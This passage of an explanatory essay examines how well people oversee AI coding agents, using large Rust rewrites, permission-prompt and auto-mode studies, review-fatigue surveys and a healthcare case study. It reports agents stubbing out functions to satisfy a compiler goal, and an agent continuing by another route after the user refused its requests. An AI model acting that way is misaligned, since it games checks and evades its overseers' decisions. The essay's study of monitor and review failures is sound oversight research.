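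Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical pieces of Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and put the answers in a table. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

Agents did all the translation. At the busiest times, about 64 of them worked at once, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute. One agent wrote a piece of code, two more looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. Sumner watched the output and, when something went wrong, usually changed the agents' instructions rather than the code. When he asked them to get every part of the program to pass the Rust compiler's checks, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which met the literal goal but defeated its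 purpose. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Deciding what counts as done is therefore a planning decision, and someone may have to make it again halfway through a project.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux it ran some 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner made the new code the main version only after every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He also read a lot of the new code alongside the original, but more than a million lines had been added, so he relied on the reviewing agents for the rest. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

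The tests missed some regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value of 64 in place of a much larger number. This cut how many long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran into the limit. A classifier would probably label the choice of that number as execution, the kind of decision people are happy to leave to agents.

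The project's finish date is also open to dispute. Tom Lockwood, a developer sceptical of the publicity, checked the public record on 27 July and found that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release (*How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood, 2026). He also found that open code changes proposed by the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Sumner had said that merging the code was not the same as releasing it. But Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. The agents finished the translation in 11 days, but people still had to decide when it was good enough to release to everyone else.

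### Copilot: the same job in small pieces

GitHub faced a similar job with the Copilot runtime, the software that runs agent sessions and connects them to tools and models. Agents wrote most of the new version, which came to more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about 14.5 weeks. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The agents' work cost about $120,000.

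GitHub advertised the port of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port, but his colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the runtime.

People again chose the language, with the team picking Rust over .NET, Microsoft's own platform. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team, unlike Sumner, replaced the old code piece by piece, through 128 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes. Old and new parts ran together, and GitHub kept shipping releases throughout. The two teams had similar tasks but chose opposite plans, each for its own practical reasons. That is what one would expect if people were choosing the plans, though two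 cases can't establish it.

GitHub checked the result with automated tests and human review, but Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. As with Bun, people chose the goal, the approach and the test of success, and left agents and automatic checks to write and verify most of the code.

A team can also keep control by rejecting work. Over ten months, the .NET team received 878 pull requests from GitHub's coding agent in its main repository and merged 535 of them, or 61%. Some of the others may still have been open when Microsoft published the figures, but the team clearly did not accept the agent's work automatically.

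### How far the claim holds

The claim that people keep the direction of software projects depends most on the 70% figure, which excludes sessions that run with nobody present. Including those sessions could raise or lower it. Suppose they make up a third of the total. If people made only 10% of the planning decisions in them, the overall average would fall to 50%. But a scheduled agent following detailed instructions is under closer human direction than many agents working with someone present. If people had made every planning decision in the unattended sessions by writing complete instructions beforehand, the average would rise to 80%.

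The classifier may also overstate how many planning decisions users make. If one in five of the decisions it attributes to users were really suggestions from Claude that the user accepted, the users' true share would be 56%. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, but both models could make the same mistake of attributing an idea to whoever typed it. For example, if the registrar pasted a chatbot's plan for the catalogue into her first prompt, both would probably attribute the whole plan to her.

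This matters because people can state a goal without having weighed the alternatives. "Rewrite this in Rust" looks the same in a log whether it comes from Sumner, who had compared several options and knew the faults of each, or from someone who has heard that Rust is fashionable. Both have made a planning decision, but only Sumner could say what would change his mind. Agents can help people weigh alternatives, as they did for the developer who asked to be challenged. They can also make this seem unnecessary, because trying the first idea is now so quick. Sumner did not expect the rewrite to work when he began, and he decided to keep it after a few days because the tests were passing. The quick trial let him weigh an option that used to be impractical because it would have taken a small team a year. Someone with less experience might have taken the same passing tests as proof that the idea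 was good.

Good evidence shows that experienced people direct software projects when they know the field and stay involved. There is much less evidence about novices, unattended agents and projects that began with an agent's plan. Both rewrites were also favourable cases, because the old program already defined what the new one should do and a large body of tests could be used to check whether it did. The registrar has no old catalogue to copy, so she has to decide what visitors will want from one, and she can't use a test suite to check whether she is right.

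## Permission prompts: whether people catch dangerous actions

The registrar has no test suite to catch mistakes, so she might rely on permission prompts to prevent serious damage. The prompts protect the museum only if she notices the one request in a long series that she should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large test of whether people notice such requests. Anthropic used the results to justify giving the job of catching them to software.

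### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Many people may click through by reflex, as Anthropic infers from this rate, but the rate alone can't show it. If 3% of an agent's requests were bad, a reviewer who refused only those would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 3% at random without reading any.

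In general, the approval rate is

A = 1 − [b·c + (1 − b)·f],

where b is the share of requests that are bad, c is the share of bad requests the person refuses, and f is the share of good requests the person refuses. For the perfect reviewer, b is 0.03, c is 1 and f is 0. But suppose only one request in 1,000 is bad, and the person catches 13.6% of those. She would still approve 97% overall if she also turned down about 3% of the good requests, say because she preferred a different command. Only about one in 220 of her refusals would then stop anything bad.

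The 97% also excludes actions people had approved in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. People write such rules deliberately, so these habits are better evidence than the approval rate that many people don't want to judge each action.

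People treat plans differently from permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are engaging with at least that share rather than approving them automatically. Plans are also easier to engage with, because a session may produce dozens of prompts but only one plan, written in ordinary language, and someone who asks for a plan probably wants to discuss it. Still, some of the rejections may be requests for a small change, and the figure doesn't show that people reject the right plans. Anthropic's experiment tested people with a bad command, so it doesn't show whether they would catch a bad plan.

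### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command at a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

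Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The overlap matters because a company could keep a person as a second check behind the software. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the software missed, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the software's. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% with the software alone to 89.6%.

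Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop could arise because testers who approve everything immediately see more prompts in an hour than those who read them, and so make up more of the later results. Habituation could also explain it, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift towards more approval and less scrutiny among people who review agents' code. The average Claude Code session has about forty actions, not all of which need approval, so the 5% figure applies mainly to unusually long sessions, which also give an agent the most opportunity to do harm.

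Suppose the agent attempts three dangerous commands over the life of the catalogue. If each catch is independent of the others, the chances of stopping all three are

0.136³ ≈ 0.25% for a person, and 0.89³ ≈ 70% for the automated check.

The chance that all three commands get past a person is about 64%. At the late-session rate of 5%, a person's chance of catching all three falls to about one in 8,000.

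Independence is a poor assumption for people, though, because some are consistently more careful than others. In the extreme case, 13.6% of people read every prompt and the rest read none. A randomly chosen person would then have a 13.6% chance of stopping all three, over fifty times the first estimate. The automated check may also fail repeatedly on the same kind of command, which would raise its chance of stopping all three from 70% towards 89%. On either assumption, people are far less likely than the software to stop all three, but the software still has a sizeable chance of missing at least one.

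### How much the objections take away

The testers had good reason to relax, because they were not working on their own projects and a command that would ruin a company's database does no harm in a throwaway environment. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 82% were more likely to grant a permission when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. However, people may take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

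If people were three times as alert on their own projects as in the study, they would catch 41% of dangerous commands and have about a 7% chance of stopping three in a row. They would need to be more than six times as alert to match the software. The artificial setting is therefore a good reason to doubt the exact 13.6% figure, but a weaker reason to doubt that the software did better.

Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of all prompts, as ordinary users do, about 30 of the 143 refusals would have happened whatever the command was, so the testers would have recognised the danger in fewer than 13.6% of cases.

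Anthropic sells the agents, so it also gains when they run longer without interruption. It reports that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. The outside vendor recorded the testers' choices, but Anthropic commissioned the study and doesn't list the commands it used. In March, when auto mode was still optional, Anthropic described it as "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August results don't contradict that, but they suggest that few people work that way.

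Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence than the experiment. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

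These percentages are a poor guide to sessions in general because they cover only flagged ones. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 in auto mode. The flagged sessions would then include about 6 seriously harmful ones with manual approval and 7 in auto mode, so the ranking would reverse. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept the prompts may have been doing riskier work.

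### Careful reviewers and unread prompts

Evidence from outside Anthropic comes mostly from surveys. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Of the 97 who reviewed code less carefully, 65 (67%) said the same, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

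The 61% figure can make the problem look worse than it is, because it includes every developer who was lax about at least one of seven kinds of action. For any single kind, the share who often approved without close review ran from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. It is also reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command without close review. Project owners should worry more that developers' care with code hardly predicted their care with actions. For example, the registrar's director might watch her compare fifty catalogue entries with the old spreadsheets and still not know whether she reads the permission prompts.

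Code and actions need separate checks because an action can do harm that never appears in the code. A command that uploads the donors' addresses to a public site may leave the catalogue's program unchanged. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky kinds of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

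Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey taken at one time can't show whether learning about incidents makes people careless, because people who approve a great deal may run into more incidents. But developers who worked on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action.

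The same developers did intervene while agents worked, but mostly for reasons other than risky commands. 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, so these figures don't measure how closely developers watch for them. The figures do fit with the high rejection rate for plans, since in both cases people push back on what the agent is trying to do.

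People's own accounts of how they handle permission prompts are more reassuring than the results of Anthropic's experiment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. More than three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, though a third said they had become less careful over time. In Anthropic's study, testers let 86% of clearly dangerous commands through. The people and settings differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But someone who intends to look harder at dangerous requests still has to notice that a request is dangerous, and may not if they are skimming.

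Even a refusal may achieve less than the person intended. After one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Similarly, if the registrar refuses to let her agent delete the duplicate photographs, it might leave them on the disk but drop them from the catalogue. To rule out other ways of removing the photographs, she has to say in the plan or in her standing instructions that every photograph must stay in the catalogue.

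### Prompts that people can understand

People can do much better than 13.6% when they understand the prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of those seven and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

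Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, including the amount of money or the recipient. More than a third of those actions were out of bounds, so people soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a session. Yan's participants also needed less than two and a half minutes in total for their decisions. The actions in Yan's study had milder consequences too, such as an unwanted lounge pass or a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed.

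Asking less often didn't help by itself. In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions automatically, and people judged only the other ten. They blocked 54% of the seven excessive actions, a slightly smaller share than the people who judged everything. Fatigue may not have had time to set in for either group.

A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came up as prompts. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who judged every action without rules. In 56 cases, people saw a prompt for an action they had said beforehand the assistant should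 never take, and they approved it in 24 of them.

Yan had added some people to this group after the random assignment ended, but the gap was no smaller without them. It is unclear why this group approved more. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so the registrar's own sense of control would be poor evidence that her prompts were stopping anything.

Some prompts are hard to judge however closely a person reads. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including real losses on people's own machines. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect; some reports fall in both groups. People rarely post about a prompt that worked, so these counts can't give a failure rate. Reading more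 carefully wouldn't have solved the problem in the 31 reports where the effect wasn't shown. If the registrar is asked to approve a script called "import", she can't tell from the prompt whether it will overwrite the original spreadsheets.

### Approval by software becomes the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. In every mode, the person still makes some decisions, including answering the agent's own questions and approving any action they have written a rule to be asked about. If auto mode's automated check blocks three actions in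 a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The change probably reduces people's say over the direction of the work less than it seems to. Most single actions carry out an existing plan, and someone who would miss most dangerous commands wasn't exercising much control by approving them. Green wanted human oversight to be tested before agencies rely on it, and approval of single actions has now done badly in that sort of test. Christiano's hope that other AI systems could do much of the checking looks more promising, at least for the narrow job of spotting a clearly dangerous command.

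Auto mode changes who decides which actions need the owner's consent. The registrar can write rules of her own, but if she never opens the settings, Anthropic's software decides. It checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside her own systems. Installing a database that only one supplier supports may be none of these, although it could determine who can maintain the catalogue in ten years. A registrar who read her permission prompts might have seen the installation coming and objected. In auto mode, she has to notice it in the plan or while watching the agent work.

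Wu and colleagues' survey gives little sign that people shift the attention they save to plans, where they already push back more often. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning were also more likely to approve all seven kinds of action without close review. The survey ran in August and September, too soon after the change of default to show its effects. A better test would plant an unsound plan among sound ones, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many people send it back.

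## Reviewing finished work: what happens when there is too much to read

Someone who missed a mistake in the plan and while the agent worked can still catch it by reviewing the finished work. But agents now produce more than people can read. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, most of them at large technology companies, and then surveyed another 80. One interviewee said that a week's commits, or saved changes to the code, had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" on reading them. It isn't clear whether these were one developer's commits or a whole team's.

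If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, the old week's changes would have taken about an hour to review. At that rate, 20,000 lines would take 50 hours, which is more than a working week.

### More changes, fewer comments

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

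The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 before the target, the company later had 310, split roughly as follows.

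| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were commenting on more pull requests than before, so human review had not collapsed. But about nine times as many changes went through without any human review, and approvals without comment nearly tripled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but if most did, comments should have risen along with approvals. Instead, the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. Cleaner code seems an unlikely explanation for the silence, because pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

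The company could still have used its reviewers sensibly, by leaving routine changes to AI and sending important ones to people, but the study doesn't show how important the unreviewed changes were. It does show that the company kept up by letting more work bypass its reviewers, since reviews that included comments never returned to their earlier speed.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

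A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests as human review declined. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, agents may have made fewer mistakes, or human review may never have caught much.

But the rate could stay flat even if more bad code were getting through. Let s be the share of changes that still contain a serious fault after review, n the chance that somebody notices the fault, and u the chance that they undo the change rather than repair it. The share of changes that people eventually revert is

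R = s · n · u.

Suppose s is 4% and n and u are both one half, so R is 1%. Now suppose review gets worse and s doubles to 8%. If developers now usually ask an agent to make repairs, u might fall to one quarter, and R would still be 1%. Less reading could also lower n, because fewer people would know the code well enough to notice something was wrong.

The company's data on bug fixes are ambiguous. A study by He and colleagues estimates that AI use multiplied developers' bug-fixing pull requests by 2.6 and their pull requests overall by 1.8, but the researchers cannot tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. After an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so authors may have just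 been busier.

Growth in the number of pull requests also lowers the revert rate. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in January, 10 of them faulty, and undo those 10 in March, when they open 1,500 pull requests. Reverts then make up 0.67% of March's total, although 1% of January's changes failed. At this company, AI's share of the work rose fastest after November 2025 and the data ended in April 2026, so faults in many of the changes had only a few months to show up.

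Some faults never lead to a revert. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that an agent had left the same thousand lines in two places, along with an unused function. The program worked, but the next person to read it had to understand both copies. Developers might also not revert a well-made feature that no customer wanted. The flat revert rate is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, which is all He and colleagues conclude from it, but it can't establish that review still works.

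### Four shortcuts and how they fail

Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 put their effort in before and after a run. The researchers distinguish four forms of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, monitoring the agent as it works, and reviewing the result. Monitoring was rare. Most participants never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning during a run, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One participant had found it better to stop an agent, rewrite the prompt and start again, because correcting the agent midway didn't get it back on track.

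This left developers with a lot to catch in the final review, and reviewing an agent's work is tiring. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out code the agent had written. After each correction, developers also felt they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Some still read every line of important code, while others used one or more of four shortcuts.

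Some relied on the agreed plan. One developer looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. This fails if the agent departs from the plan, and it can fail even if the agent follows it, because no plan contains every decision. The museum registrar's plan might include merging duplicate records but not specify which to keep when two records list different donors. The agent has to choose, and the result will still appear to match the plan.

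Others relied on passing tests, which cover only what somebody thought to check. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. If it assumes that an undated vase was made in the year the museum acquired it, it may write a test that expects that year, and the test will pass. Older tests can also mislead. Several people Lyu and colleagues interviewed worried about the standards they used to judge agents, and one said that teams use existing tests because they are there, even though an agent may have found a better solution than the tests allow. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure these captured everything the designer wanted, but few projects meet that condition.

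The third shortcut was skimming. One developer glanced over the functions in the new code, then compared the agent's summary of its changes with the reasons it had given for them. If the two agreed, the developer concluded that the agent had done the right thing. But this only compares one part of the agent's account with another. Skimming also makes it easier to spot something odd than something missing. If the agent forgot to remove donors' addresses from the public pages, the registrar might not see any suspicious line.

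Finally, developers trusted the agent with unfamiliar work, such as using a software library that was new to them. They checked this work the least, although it was also where they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of faults independently, both will miss 4%, but if they miss the same faults, both will miss 20%.

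AI reviewers seem to agree with each other more than human reviewers do, at least about scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. Agreement between two agents is therefore probably less reassuring than agreement between two people, though a shared criticism may well be correct, and the result may not apply to code.

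Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as a way to cope with an unmanageable amount of work, not as laziness. Experienced developers know the risks. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 of them. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

### Losing track of one's own project

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who build something with an agent understand the result. They randomly assigned computer science students to one of two AI systems, both based on GPT-4.1 (April 2025), and analysed results from 54 students. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write the program themselves or adapt the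 examples.

Everyone had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. The students then answered 12 questions about their own program without looking at it, apart from any extracts in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, and both groups had only the chatbot for this. The researchers hadn't told them in advance about the questions or the extension.

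The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately, but their answers about their programs were worse on three of the four kinds of question.

| Question about the student's own program | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
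| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would have scored 50% on the second question, so the agent group could barely recognise their own code. That may not matter much to someone directing a project, since the two versions did the same thing. Not knowing what a piece of code is for is a more serious gap. The agent group could predict the effect of a change as well as the others could (last row), which is more encouraging. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who use agents still learn how a website behaves without learning how its code works.

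In the extension task, the agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The early advantage had therefore mostly gone, though the study is too small to show that the groups were equal. In a statistical model of the results, starting from better code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points and understanding the code less lowered it by about 20, which may explain why the advantage shrank. These are estimates from correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign how well people understood their code.

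Careful review may have helped a little. The 7 students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the 6 who let changes through automatically. However, the careful reviewers had also done better on an earlier web programming quiz. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%, so reading an agent's code may not teach people as much as writing their own.

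Students who work on a small game for an hour or two don't represent people who spend months on a project well. Outside a study, people extending a program can also usually still use their agent. The students noticed that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it. One asked what the point of learning was if the AI could build it.

Someone directing a long project needs to understand it well enough to judge what the agent says about it. Suppose another museum asks the registrar to share her records, and the agent tells her this would mean rebuilding the catalogue. If she doesn't know how the catalogue stores the records, she can't tell whether that is true. If she then turns down the request, a log would show a planning decision made by her, even though the agent's answer determined it. Losing track of how a project works can therefore reduce people's influence without reducing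 their share of the decisions.

Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for what happens when a team accepts code before anyone can explain it or change it safely. Developers often do this knowingly. One knew there was a "landmine" in some AI-written code but felt forced to keep going. Another said that when the time comes to reorganise such code, "you have no way to begin". Some teams hand a bug they can't understand back to an agent and rerun the tests. In the survey, only 54% of respondents rated this approach effective, the lowest score of the 12 practices they judged.

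This loss of understanding is arguably not new. As one of the interviewees pointed out, programmers once checked the machine code that their compilers produced, and almost all eventually stopped. But a compiler translates a program that already states what the computer should do, while an agent fills in what the person left out, so some of the project's decisions may exist only in code that nobody has read. Another proposal is to keep the specification and tests and have an agent rewrite the program from scratch when necessary. That would work as long as the specification recorded everything people relied on. If the catalogue's search ignored accents and nobody had written that down, the next version could lack that feature without anyone having decided to remove it.

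### A platform its owner could not check by reading

Some people who run software projects cannot read the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice's software platform, which handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. The woman who ran the project had no formal training in software and could not have built it herself. Agents wrote the code and did most of the technical review. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records where they could.

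She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. After the agent wrote the code, the change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the original conversation. It then went to a private copy of the platform, where she tried it out. No change reached the live platform until she approved it. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question and compare their answers.

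She had handed over most of the technical work but kept control of what became permanent. The main agent read a file of project rules at the start of every session. Agents could propose new lessons for later sessions, but only the ones she approved were kept. File and folder permissions kept the agents away from the live data, including patients' records, even when she wasn't paying attention.

She could tell whether a page worked by trying it, but she could not see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. For those she relied on other software, and was misled. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that the process had produced a usable backup. One audit stopped running without producing a warning. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so checks that failed to run did not lower the rate.

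A pass rate that counts only the checks that return a result can rise when checks break. Suppose a platform has 100 checks, of which 90 return a result and 88 pass. The reported pass rate is 98%, although only 88 of the 100 checks passed. If the two failing checks then break and stop returning results, the reported rate rises to 100%.

The most damaging error came from a monitor that could make changes automatically. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. If the monitor could only have alerted the owner, the false alarm would just have taken some of her time.

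She became suspicious of her own safeguards. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. To see whether a test worked, she had the original fault recreated and confirmed that the test failed. When Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security risks and requirements, the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it shows only that the checks existed, and several of her other checks had not worked.

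The agents that reviewed the code came from the same family of models as the one that wrote it, so they may have shared its blind spots. The study also can't show that her methods reduced the number of faults. It involves one person, who helped create the system and its safeguards and may have remembered both favourably. Her account of the failures is more convincing than the rest, since she had little reason to exaggerate them.

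### What can replace reading everything

A substitute for reading helps someone keep control if bad work would have changed its result and the person could then have acted on that result. By that standard, the healthcare operator's most reliable protection was the limit on what agents could access, because it didn't depend on her noticing anything. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 81% of respondents rated enforcing such limits outside the agent's instructions as effective.

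She could refuse a change before each release, but she still needed a way to judge whether she should. The case study doesn't report how often she refused one. She judged visible features by trying them, but for hidden ones she needed tests that she had seen fail when they should. A registrar could check backups in the same way, by restoring last night's copy to a spare computer and looking up a few objects. This would reveal an empty backup, whereas a "backup complete" message might appear even if the backup was empty.

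Sampling can also replace a lot of reading when errors are widespread. If 2% of the catalogue's entries are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%,

and with 150 entries it rises to about 95%. She can do this by comparing entries with the old spreadsheets, without reading any code. But sampling is nearly useless against a single serious mistake. If one entry in 30,000 reveals a donor's address, a sample of 150 has only a 0.5% chance of including it. For that she needs a search of every public page for the addresses in the donor file, and she should plant a false address first to make sure that the search can find one.

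Other substitutes for reading the work mostly reassured people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with an AI review showed only that a review had taken place. A low revert rate, a high pass rate or agreement between two agents could each look just as good when something was wrong. These measures can still be useful as warnings, since a sudden jump in reverts would deserve attention. AI reviewers can also find real faults, and the healthcare operator used their findings to improve her tests. But they can miss faults too, so a review that reports none doesn't prove the work is sound.

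None of these checks would have alerted the registrar to a database that only one supplier supports, because the catalogue could pass every test and match every spreadsheet anyway. To keep control of choices like that, she has to know about them, but she doesn't need to read all the code. She could require the agent to list every outside product the catalogue depends on, have someone independent check the list against the installed software, and ask what it would take to replace each product.

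## Research inside AI laboratories: how much steering agents still need

Researchers often have no known answer to check an agent's work against, because they run experiments to learn something nobody knows yet. Someone has to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the result answers it. AI laboratories are a good place to see how much of that judgement people still supply, because their staff know agents well, can use new models before anyone else and have good reason to hand over whatever work they can. But the laboratories also produce most of the figures about themselves, and they may want to look either far ahead or firmly in control.

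### Three agent-workdays for every human one

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours, equivalent to roughly one agent per person running day and night. As recently as May, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

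Running time is a poor guide to how much agents achieve. An agent that spends all night retrying a failed command adds more running time than one that fixes the fault in ten minutes.

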